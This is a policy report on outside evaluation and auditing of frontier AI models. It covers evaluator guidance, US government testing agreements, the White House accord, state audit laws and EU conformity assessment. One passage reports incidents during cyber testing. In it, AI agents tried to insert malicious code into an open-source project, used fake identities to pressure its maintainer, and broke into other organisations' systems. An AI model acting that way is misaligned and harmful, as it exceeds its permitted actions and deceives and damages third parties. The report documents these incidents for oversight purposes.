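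Laws and official codes can also turn a research principle into a duty. The network notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the test supports the conclusion), external validity (the conclusion holds outside the test) and reproducibility (someone else can get the same result). Guidance might matter in court even where no law adopts it, if a judge accepts it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

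Much of the guidance is worded too loosely to work well as a contract term or legal rule. An auditor can check whether an evaluator kept the logs, or used separate questions for tuning and for the final score. But the network often asks evaluators only to "consider" something, such as the risk of contamination, and an evaluator can do that without changing the evaluation. Lawmakers who want to adopt the guidance would have to decide which suggestions to turn into requirements.

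### Where evaluators agree

Groups outside government are also trying to write common rules. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (Romero, Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Evals-Consensus initiative published guidance in June 2026 based on a public consultation and a Delphi study. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. This shows the organisers where opinions converge without letting the most senior or talkative people dominate. The guidance covers how to construct, document, maintain and use evaluations and how to report their results. People and organisations from several sectors signed a public statement in support.

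The study probably drew on a systematic review of evaluation practices in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which was already being used in a Delphi study on consensus standards. Two reviewers worked on each step to reduce bias, and the team asked a broad group of experts for comments, but it warned that relying on highly cited work might under-represent newer or marginal views. If the study started from the practices in that review, its experts were mostly judging practices that were already well known. Their agreement shows that the practices are acceptable to many evaluators, but not that following them makes evaluations better at predicting a model's behavior. The signatures are even weaker evidence, since people who disagreed had no reason to sign.

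In February 2026 the government institutes published a list of agreed practices and open questions, announced in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. UK AISI reported that the participants couldn't agree on how flexible a template for evaluators' reports should be. A strict template makes reports easier to compare, but may not suit very different kinds of tests. Without an agreed template, reports on outside assessments of frontier developers vary widely in substance and style, according to Brundage and colleagues, who also found that many system cards mention outside evaluators without naming them or describing their methods.

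Three members of the network later offered their own answers to other open questions, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises:

- Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole AI system in realistic conditions.
- France's institute advised evaluators with little money or time to start from the decision that their work will inform. They should ask which results would change it, and run a light test before a deep one.
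- Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except about details that could help someone misuse a model or contaminate a test.

The Canadian institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by ISED, adds that a report should let readers judge the quality and limits of an evaluation and, where feasible, let other evaluators repeat it. An exception for dangerous details is reasonable, but someone has to decide what counts as dangerous, and a developer could also claim the exception to hide an embarrassing result.

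### What the guidance leaves out

The network's guide excludes many of the tests that matter most for frontier models, including attacks on safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether a model helps people do something they couldn't do before. It also leaves out agents (models that use tools and carry out long tasks by themselves), though it refers readers to other publications on them, including AI 800-2. The members plan to pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance. For now, official guidance gives evaluators detailed advice on running multiple-choice tests but much less on testing whether a model would deceive its developer.

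None of these documents explains how to audit an AI company. The NIST outline discusses governance, but mainly to help organisations plan their own evaluations. An outsider checking whether a developer followed its safety framework needs to know which records to request, how to tell whether they are complete, which employees to interview without their managers, and how sure she must be before signing off. AI 800-2 could help her check the 86% figure in a developer's report, but not whether the managers who approved the release had seen it, or whether the company ran the test five times and reported the best result.

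The guidance also sets no conditions for who may call themselves an evaluator. The network wrote its guide partly for newcomers, and expects their first tests to include automated ones. The network doesn't ask them to have qualifications, to disclose who pays them or to turn down work for a company in which they own shares. Formal accreditation could impose such conditions, but the guidance doesn't require it. Someone with no experience can therefore run a public benchmark with free software and advertise as a third-party evaluator who follows international best practice.

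## What do government institutes test themselves, and on what terms?

CAISI and Britain's AISI help to write official guidance and also test models themselves. The two jobs support each other, because testers learn which methods fail and can warn other evaluators. For example, CAISI has drafted advice on measuring uplift (how much a model helps people do something), a topic the international network's July guide left out. NIST is taking comments on the draft until February 2027.

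By December 2026 CAISI was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) reports that President Trump had ordered the government to rename AI "super intelligence". According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators and leads the government's unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign AI and opposes "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, so it promotes the industry whose products it tests.

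Britain founded AISI in 2023, and AISI says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in roughly its first two years. It too relies on companies' cooperation. The British government has memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that commit them to work with AISI, and a research partnership with Google DeepMind provides for shared data and joint publications.

### Testing by agreement

CAISI signed its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. They led to a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the American and British institutes published that November. On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the first two to reflect the commerce secretary's directions and the AI Action Plan.

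NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements that let CAISI test models before and after release and do joint research with the developers. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals don't hide what the models can do.

Experts from other government agencies can join the evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, so an official who is cleared to know how a weapon works can judge whether a model's answer about it is correct.

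By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that developers still hadn't released. That is about two a month since August 2024, but NIST's announcement doesn't name the models or describe how thoroughly CAISI tested them. CAISI has said that its work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later patched, according to *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026). NIST's announcement mentions no power to delay a release or to demand a model that a company doesn't want to share.

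### Testing without consent

CAISI needs nobody's permission to test an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It has published assessments of several Chinese ones, including models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own cloud servers, without sending any requests to Z.ai. To check its setup, it reproduced two of the scores Z.ai had reported.

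CAISI then ran its own tests, and the results were less favorable. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a public coding benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On PortBench, a coding test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 42% and 61%. The wider gap on PortBench could mean that GLM-5.2 was trained on some of the public questions, or just that PortBench is harder and separates models better. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

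GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused in 10 tasks that involved developing a working software exploit. CAISI warned that anyone who runs an open-weight model can get around its safeguards anyway.

Even this assessment depended partly on American companies. To compare capabilities, CAISI used versions of Claude and GPT models that had some safeguards switched off and aren't available to the public. Other researchers can therefore repeat the GLM-5.2 tests on the public benchmarks, but not the whole comparison.

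The public learns much less about the American models that CAISI tests by agreement. In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Senator Ted Budd (2026), in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, objected that such reports help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. CAISI released its GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17 and later reported on two more Chinese models, Kimi K3 (jointly with AISI) and GLM-5.3. NIST's list of CAISI's work since June includes no assessment devoted to an American model.

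### The June order and the August framework

Trump signed the new order on June 2, 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials with its ability to find and exploit software flaws. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. In the same 60 days, agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to covered models.

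Under the order, that access lasts up to 30 days, counted back from the model's release to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom the government helps to choose. Most news reports count back from public release instead. If those partners got a model a month before the public, the government could see it two months before public release. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer only three days.

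An earlier draft of the order asked for much more. Developers would have shared models at least 90 days before public release, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in May. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump then cancelled a signing ceremony planned for May 21, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) links the change in the order to industry complaints. But *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that the signed text was nearly identical to a draft Politico published on May 22. Officials may therefore have already shortened the 90-day period when Trump cancelled the ceremony.

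The White House said it finished the framework by its August 1 deadline. On August 4 it briefed selected companies, and decided not to publish the text. Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks, which Nolan (2026) summarises in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

| | June order (public) | August framework (leaked) |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capabilities | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, neither clearly defined |
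| Which version | Models under development | As close to launch-ready as possible |
| Who decides or reviews | The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials | Officials from several agencies review the models |
| Protection for developers | Terms on confidentiality, security and intellectual property | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
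| Trusted partners | Government and developers choose them together | Not known |

Results from testing a nearly finished model are more likely to apply to the product people use. But testing this late means the government may not see the model during the months when the developer's own staff are already using it.

The order doesn't mention CAISI, although it requires agencies to consult the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Gizmodo reports that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. In August the White House was still deciding what role NIST would play in evaluating the models, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

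The order rules out mandatory licensing, but a company may still hesitate to refuse. In June the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company on security before they returned (Forlini, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told O'Brien that giving the NSA director so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it is clashing with.

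### Should the framework be public?

The White House has said little to justify keeping the framework private. The order classifies the cyber benchmarking but not the framework. When asked, an official replied only that the government doesn't have to broadcast everything that is unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

Other arguments for secrecy are stronger. A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to pass them. A hostile government that knew the threshold and the methods could work out which abilities the United States fears and which ones its tests would miss. Companies may also share more if they trust the government to keep their secrets. Even Budd, who wants CAISI to publish, acknowledges the risk that adversaries will steal American technology.

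These are good reasons to hide the questions, and perhaps the threshold, but they don't justify hiding from the public who reviews a model, what developers must hand over or how developers can contest a decision.

Twenty-eight organisations wrote to Trump on September 9 asking for the framework's release. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an AI policy non-profit, led the coalition with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts, but wanted to see the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They were mainly concerned about accountability, because a government that sees models first could restrict the public's access to them under rules that nobody outside government can examine. They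 also argued that Congress needs to see the framework while it writes laws on the same subject.

The coalition also argues that secrecy favors the largest companies. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its preview. This argument is weaker if the leaks are right, because the framework excludes open models and probably most less advanced ones, so few small developers would have anything to submit. They could still lose business. Nolan reports that some worry customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. A developer that can't read the rules also can't tell customers why its model never needed a review.

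The government could answer most of these objections by publishing the procedure while keeping the tests classified. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished.

### How public and private testers work together

Government institutes also use private evaluators to test more models than they could alone. In February 2025 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, chose Scale AI as the first outside company authorised to test models on its behalf. According to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*, the two would jointly develop criteria for testing models in areas such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. Developers of any size could then have a model tested once and, if they chose, share the results with AI safety institutes around the world.

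Scale argued that without such help, governments would have to build their own testing facilities and still couldn't meet demand. This is plausible, but because sharing is optional, a developer can withhold a bad result from the institutes. Also, Scale's main business is selling training data to AI companies, so it could end up testing its own customers' models.

The institutes also share tools. CAISI ran some of its GLM-5.2 tests with Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation software, and used benchmarks from university researchers and OpenAI alongside its own. Inspect is free, so small non-profits can use it too.

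In spring 2026 CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit, agreed to develop evaluation methods using OpenMined's software, including PySyft, which lets researchers analyse private data without seeing it or getting a copy. An evaluator who sends secret questions to a developer risks leaking them, and a developer that hands over a model risks losing control of it. The aim is to allow rigorous tests even when nobody can share the model, the data or the benchmark, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*. If this works, private evaluators could run some tests that now require either a government's security clearance or a great deal of trust. Someone would still have to check separately that the developer had connected the right model.

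### Could government do all the high-stakes testing?

Government institutes don't sell AI or depend on developers' fees, and they can use classified knowledge, so some people would prefer them to do all the testing for catastrophic risks. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend in-house government work for the most sensitive tests, such as those for advanced bioweapons. Doing every high-stakes test in-house would be much harder.

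CAISI's pace of about two evaluations a month is probably enough to test each major release from the five companies with agreements once. If each company releases a major model about every 110 days, as Gomez and colleagues estimate for the industry, the five would release roughly 17 a year. But testing each model once would leave little time to repeat tests, check updates or examine several kinds of risk in depth.

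Hiring more testers is difficult, partly because frontier developers pay far more than governments do. The June order called for more cybersecurity recruits through the US Tech Force, a federal hiring scheme launched the previous December. The scheme had recruited 10 people by late May, according to Defense One. The Trump administration had also significantly cut staff and funding at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which has several tasks under the order.

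Politicians can also interfere with the testers. CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, left after four days in spring 2026. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), officials reportedly forced the departure. The pause on publishing came about a month after Burns's successor signed the new agreements. A government institute that displeases the White House can lose its director or its permission to publish, much as a private evaluator can lose access by displeasing a developer. If the government were the only tester, nobody else would have the evidence to contradict it.

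The testing is also limited in scope. The order's benchmarking covers only cyber capabilities. CAISI also looks at biological and chemical risks, but its published mandate doesn't mention models that act against their developers' intentions, or whether a company follows its own safety framework. AISI's research programme is broader and includes work with Google DeepMind on monitoring models' reasoning.

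Government testers can also cause harm by accident. Nolan reports that in July 2026, during AISI's cyber tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that AI agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer to approve it. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards. It disclosed the incident and began building tighter network controls and live monitoring.

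Private testers have made similar mistakes. In a test of a Meta model, a setup error by the security firm Irregular gave the model internet access, and the model broke into another company's systems. The two incidents don't show which kind of tester is safer, but governments should set the same containment rules for their own institutes as for private evaluators.

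## When must an AI company in the United States bring in outside evaluators?

As of early December 2026, no American law in force requires a frontier developer to hire a private evaluator. CAISI's testing agreements and the framework under the June 2026 executive order are both voluntary. Six large companies have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by the end of December. Illinois will require an annual audit by law from January 1, 2028. California has passed two laws about who may do such work, and Virginia is studying whether to license the people who do it.

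### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, are not among them.

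The accord is two pages long. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should also stop models from hacking into systems or entering them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
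3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders.

The words about hacking followed incidents at three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar accidents.

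In the third layer, an outsider assesses the company's controls, so a company might meet this commitment without letting anyone outside test a model. An auditor could confirm that a monitoring system raises alerts and that employees respond to them, but never learn which dangerous behavior the system misses.

The accord set no dates. The companies agreed some on December 3 with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

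| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

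As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the other deadlines is also awkward, because an auditor needs settled criteria before starting, but companies don't have to set minimum standards for their controls until a month after they hire the auditor. An auditor who starts before the standards are set could push for stricter ones, or end up auditing against standards she helped to write.

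A company that misses these dates does not break the law. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that the task force has no statutory authority. Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding". Companies may still take it seriously after Anthropic faced export controls in June.

A company that quietly breaks a promise to use outside evaluators could face more risk than one that does so openly. From 2027, Illinois will prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company could then face a penalty for falsely claiming that an independent auditor checks its bioweapons safeguards.

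### Who counts as an independent auditor?

In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, objects that the accord leaves out the rules that would make an audit credible: who qualifies to do the work, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise, and announce by the deadline that they had hired an external auditor, with assessments of very different rigor. One might hire specialists for three months, with access to logs and staff. The other might pay for a one-week review of a narrow part of its controls by a firm that helped design them.

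Desai wants the signatories to agree on minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of the auditors' work. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so rules like these would probably bring it business, and strict ones could shut out non-profits such as METR that know the models well but aren't audit firms. Still, her description of the gap may be right even if her remedy is wrong. The accord uses "auditor" and "evaluator" interchangeably.

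Under the accord, the external auditor reports to the board committee, and the list of deadlines also doesn't include publishing the auditor's findings. A company could therefore receive a damning report and fully keep its promise without releasing any of it.

### The case for letting the industry police itself

Trump has resisted calls for new safety rules and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord leaves open whether its measures will later become law.

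There are decent reasons to start with voluntary audits. The accord's signatories are due to have auditors about three months after signing, while Illinois developers have roughly 18 months between the governor's signature and the first audit duty. Nobody has much experience auditing frontier developers, so a legislature that wrote detailed criteria now might lock in bad ones. A year of voluntary audits could show which records auditors need and which questions they can answer.

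That would only work if people outside the companies could learn from the results, which the accord doesn't guarantee. The companies also choose the auditor and agree on the scope. Self-policing is least effective for the companies that need oversight most, because a developer that dislikes scrutiny can decline to sign.

Clayton may take a middle course by letting industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation, a body that writes and enforces rules for its own members, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Clayton knows the model well, having once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for stockbrokers. But FINRA can enforce its rules effectively because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it. An AI developer could leave a purely voluntary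 body and keep selling its models.

### What Illinois will require

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. The rest of this section relies mostly on the law's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

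**Who is covered.** The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including their affiliates' revenue. A start-up with an equally powerful model but $80 million in revenue is not covered, and neither is a large company that only builds products on someone else's model. A company that crosses both thresholds after the start date has 90 days before the duty begins.

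The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the act's section on safety frameworks. That section requires the developer to publish a framework and follow it, publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and avoid misleading statements about any of this. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

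The developer chooses those thresholds, which limits what the audit can achieve. If one company promises to test before release whether each model can help someone make bioweapons, and forgets once, the auditor would have to report a deviation. If another company promises only to "consider appropriate testing" and does very little, the auditor might find no deviation. The act requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and agreed industry best practices, which may discourage very weak frameworks, but it doesn't set a minimum that frameworks must meet.

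Outside testing of the models themselves remains optional. A framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, and each transparency report must summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used no third-party evaluators could apparently comply by reporting that it used none.

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

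These rules exclude an auditor who owns shares in the developer. They don't expressly bar a consultant who designed a company's safeguards last year from auditing them, and the act doesn't specify whether a large consulting contract counts as a financial interest. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which in American accounting normally means rules for auditing financial statements. Frontier AI has no equally accepted set. A careful auditor would borrow the accountants' ethics rules and decline to audit safeguards they had designed. Otherwise the main protection is disclosure, because the audit report must list the people involved, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them.

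The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the act. It can impose security rules, such as requiring auditors to work on its premises and restricting their notes and copies. The act doesn't mention access to the model itself. An auditor who wanted to run their own tests would have to argue that the audit required them, and the act provides no procedure for resolving a disagreement.

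The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", any material deviations and the reasons for them, the audit methods and the kinds of information reviewed. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

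By default, officials see no more than the public does. The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general receive the redacted copy, and if they request access, the developer can still make the same kinds of redaction. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so lawmakers apparently expected that officials might sometimes get one.

Only the attorney general can sue to enforce the act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer violates the act by skipping the audit or by failing to follow its own framework, so an audit report could give the attorney general the evidence for a case. Like the accord, the act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. The 30 days for publication start only when the developer receives the report.

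The Daily Herald reports that lawmakers amended the bill after hearing concerns from Senate Republicans, the group Secure AI, Anthropic and the emergency management agency. The amendments clarified the auditors' qualifications and the protection of proprietary information, postponed the start from 2027 to 2028, and made clear that private citizens can't sue under the act.

### California, New York and Virginia

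California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, cover much the same companies as the Illinois law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as following a common template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. But neither California nor New York has an equivalent to Illinois's audit requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Both states rely on developers' own disclosures. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to report the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. A company that used none must disclose that, which puts some pressure on it to use them.

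California then passed two laws about evaluators in September 2026, the first of which, SB 813, covers IVOs. By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must start selecting and regulating organisations that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, and it must hold working groups on standards and procedures, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Earlier drafts gave this work to a new commission, but the final law doesn't create one. The California State Senate describes the scheme as voluntary, so no developer has to hire an IVO.

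An early version of SB 813 gave developers a strong reason to take part. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Lawmakers dropped this presumption, so the final law does less to attract developers, but a careless certifier also can't help a developer defeat an injured person's claim. The value of an IVO's approval will depend on how much weight customers, insurers and judges give it.

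The second law, AB 1405, imposes requirements on auditors but not on developers. The Government Operations Agency must open a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors' main duties are to give the company a signed report and to refuse work if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. This independence rule is broader than the Illinois one and could well exclude the consultant who designed the safeguards.

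The law's limits on employment between auditors and the companies they audit became weaker as it passed through the legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version bars them from seeking or negotiating a job with the company while they take part in the audit. Auditors who hope for a job offer soon after the audit still have a reason to be lenient.

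Virginia's HB 797 directs the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the licensing of independent verification organizations (IVOs) and recommend legislation, but it places no obligations on developers or auditors. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as planned. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised on the ones in Illinois and California, so its forecast may be optimistic.

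| Law | Who is covered | What outsiders examine | What they must be shown | What is published | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the act's rules on frameworks and reports | All materials reasonably necessary, unredacted | Summary and redacted audit report | Attorney general |
| California SB 53 (2026) | Large frontier developers, with some duties for smaller ones | Only what the developer chooses | Only what the developer chooses | Developer's framework and model reports | Attorney general |
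| New York RAISE Act (2027) | Large frontier developers | Only what the developer chooses | Only what the developer chooses | Developer's framework and model reports | Attorney general |
| California SB 813 (by 2028) | Organisations that want to be IVOs | Risks of AI systems, if a developer takes part | Depends on the agreement with the developer | IVOs report yearly to the agency and legislature | Government Operations Agency |
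| California AB 1405 (2029) | People and firms that sell or conduct covered AI audits | Depends on the audit | Depends on the contract, or on another law | Register of auditors | Government Operations Agency, which can remove auditors and refer cases to the attorney general |
| Virginia HB 797 (2026) | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | Recommendations to legislators | Nobody yet |

### What Congress could change

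Congress has not required AI companies to bring in outside evaluators. A draft called the Great American AI Act includes a part on independent verification, but it is not law. Bills that haven't passed by January 2027, when the Congress elected in November 2026 meets, will lapse, so supporters of a federal audit requirement would have to introduce it again.

The Illinois act requires the state's emergency management agency to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that developers may follow instead of the state's rules. To qualify, a federal document must require serious-incident reporting and independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois, and must address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way. The White House accord wouldn't qualify in its present form because none of its four layers requires companies to report incidents to anyone outside the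 company.

This arrangement could make voluntary federal guidance enforceable under Illinois law for developers that opt in. A developer that chooses to follow a designated document must declare that choice to the state, and after that, any failure to meet the federal standard violates Illinois law.

### One audit in 2028

Suppose an invented company, Larkspur, had $2 billion in revenue in 2027, trains models above the computing threshold, and has joined the White House accord.

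In January 2028 Larkspur must have its framework on its website, and the company owes its first Illinois audit. It hires an audit firm in February. In March it releases a new model and a transparency report, in which it mentions that a non-profit spent two weeks testing whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Every three months it sends the emergency management agency a summary of the risks from its own staff's use of its models. It also renews a disclosure statement listing its contacts and main owners, and pays its share of the cost of administering the law.

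The auditors work in Larkspur's offices and can't take their notes home. In its framework, Larkspur promises to assess a new model's risks before employees use it widely, but the auditors find from the logs that engineers used the March model for five weeks before anyone assessed it. Larkspur explains that the assessment team was understaffed. The auditors conclude that the company substantially complied, but they call the lapse a material deviation and recommend a technical block on early use. They deliver the report on September 1, so Larkspur must publish its summary and redacted copy by October 1.

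The attorney general could then sue Larkspur for breaking its own framework. The maximum penalty for a first violation, $1 million, is a little over four hours of the company's revenue. Bad publicity and worried customers might cost it more.

The same report would probably cover much of what the accord expects from an external auditor, because it includes a detailed assessment of internal controls, and Larkspur could send it to its board committee. But it might omit the controls meant to stop a model from breaking into another company's servers during a test, which is also part of the accord. The Illinois act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A break-in of this kind would usually do far less harm, so an auditor who kept to the Illinois definition might never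 look at those controls.

Neither California nor New York requires an audit, so Larkspur's wouldn't replace anything it must do in either state. It would still have to provide its framework, model reports and incident reports under both states' laws, though it could reuse much of the same material. The audit wouldn't count as an IVO's assessment in California unless the state had designated the audit firm as an IVO, and the agency might still be choosing its first ones. To repeat the audit in 2029, the firm would first have to join California's register if the work fell within AB 1405's definition. Virginia might also have its own licence by then.

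None of these laws required the non-profit's two weeks of testing in March, which Larkspur arranged voluntarily. Larkspur's only legal duty was to report how far outsiders had been involved.

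## How do the European Union, Britain and Singapore organise outside evaluation?

The European Union's AI Act will require an outside check on some AI products before companies can sell them. Britain has no such law and is trying to build a market of AI assurance firms that buyers can trust. Singapore has matched companies that use AI with specialist testers, and has published what they learned.

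### The European Union's checks on products

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties start in stages. It has separate rules for AI systems, which are products built for a particular use, and for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Among the systems that companies may lawfully sell, two "high-risk" groups face the strictest rules. The first group covers sensitive uses listed in the act, such as choosing whom to hire. The second covers AI that serves as a safety component in a product, such as a medical device, for which EU product law already requires an outside check.

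Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. Providers do most of these assessments in-house, but in some cases they must use a *notified body*, a testing or certification organisation that a national government has designated for this work.

Many high-risk systems don't need a notified body. Among the sensitive uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can need one. Adding high-risk AI to a product doesn't automatically mean the product needs one either, according to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the act in July. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid using a notified body by following harmonised standards, European standards that the law accepts as evidence of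 compliance. Manufacturers keep that option when they add AI.

Each notified body may assess only the types of AI system for which a government has designated it. A body approved for AI in medical devices can't automatically assess face recognition. The European Commission, the EU's executive, will itself assess systems that need a third-party check and fall under its AI Office. That office mainly supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same developer or a company in the same group.

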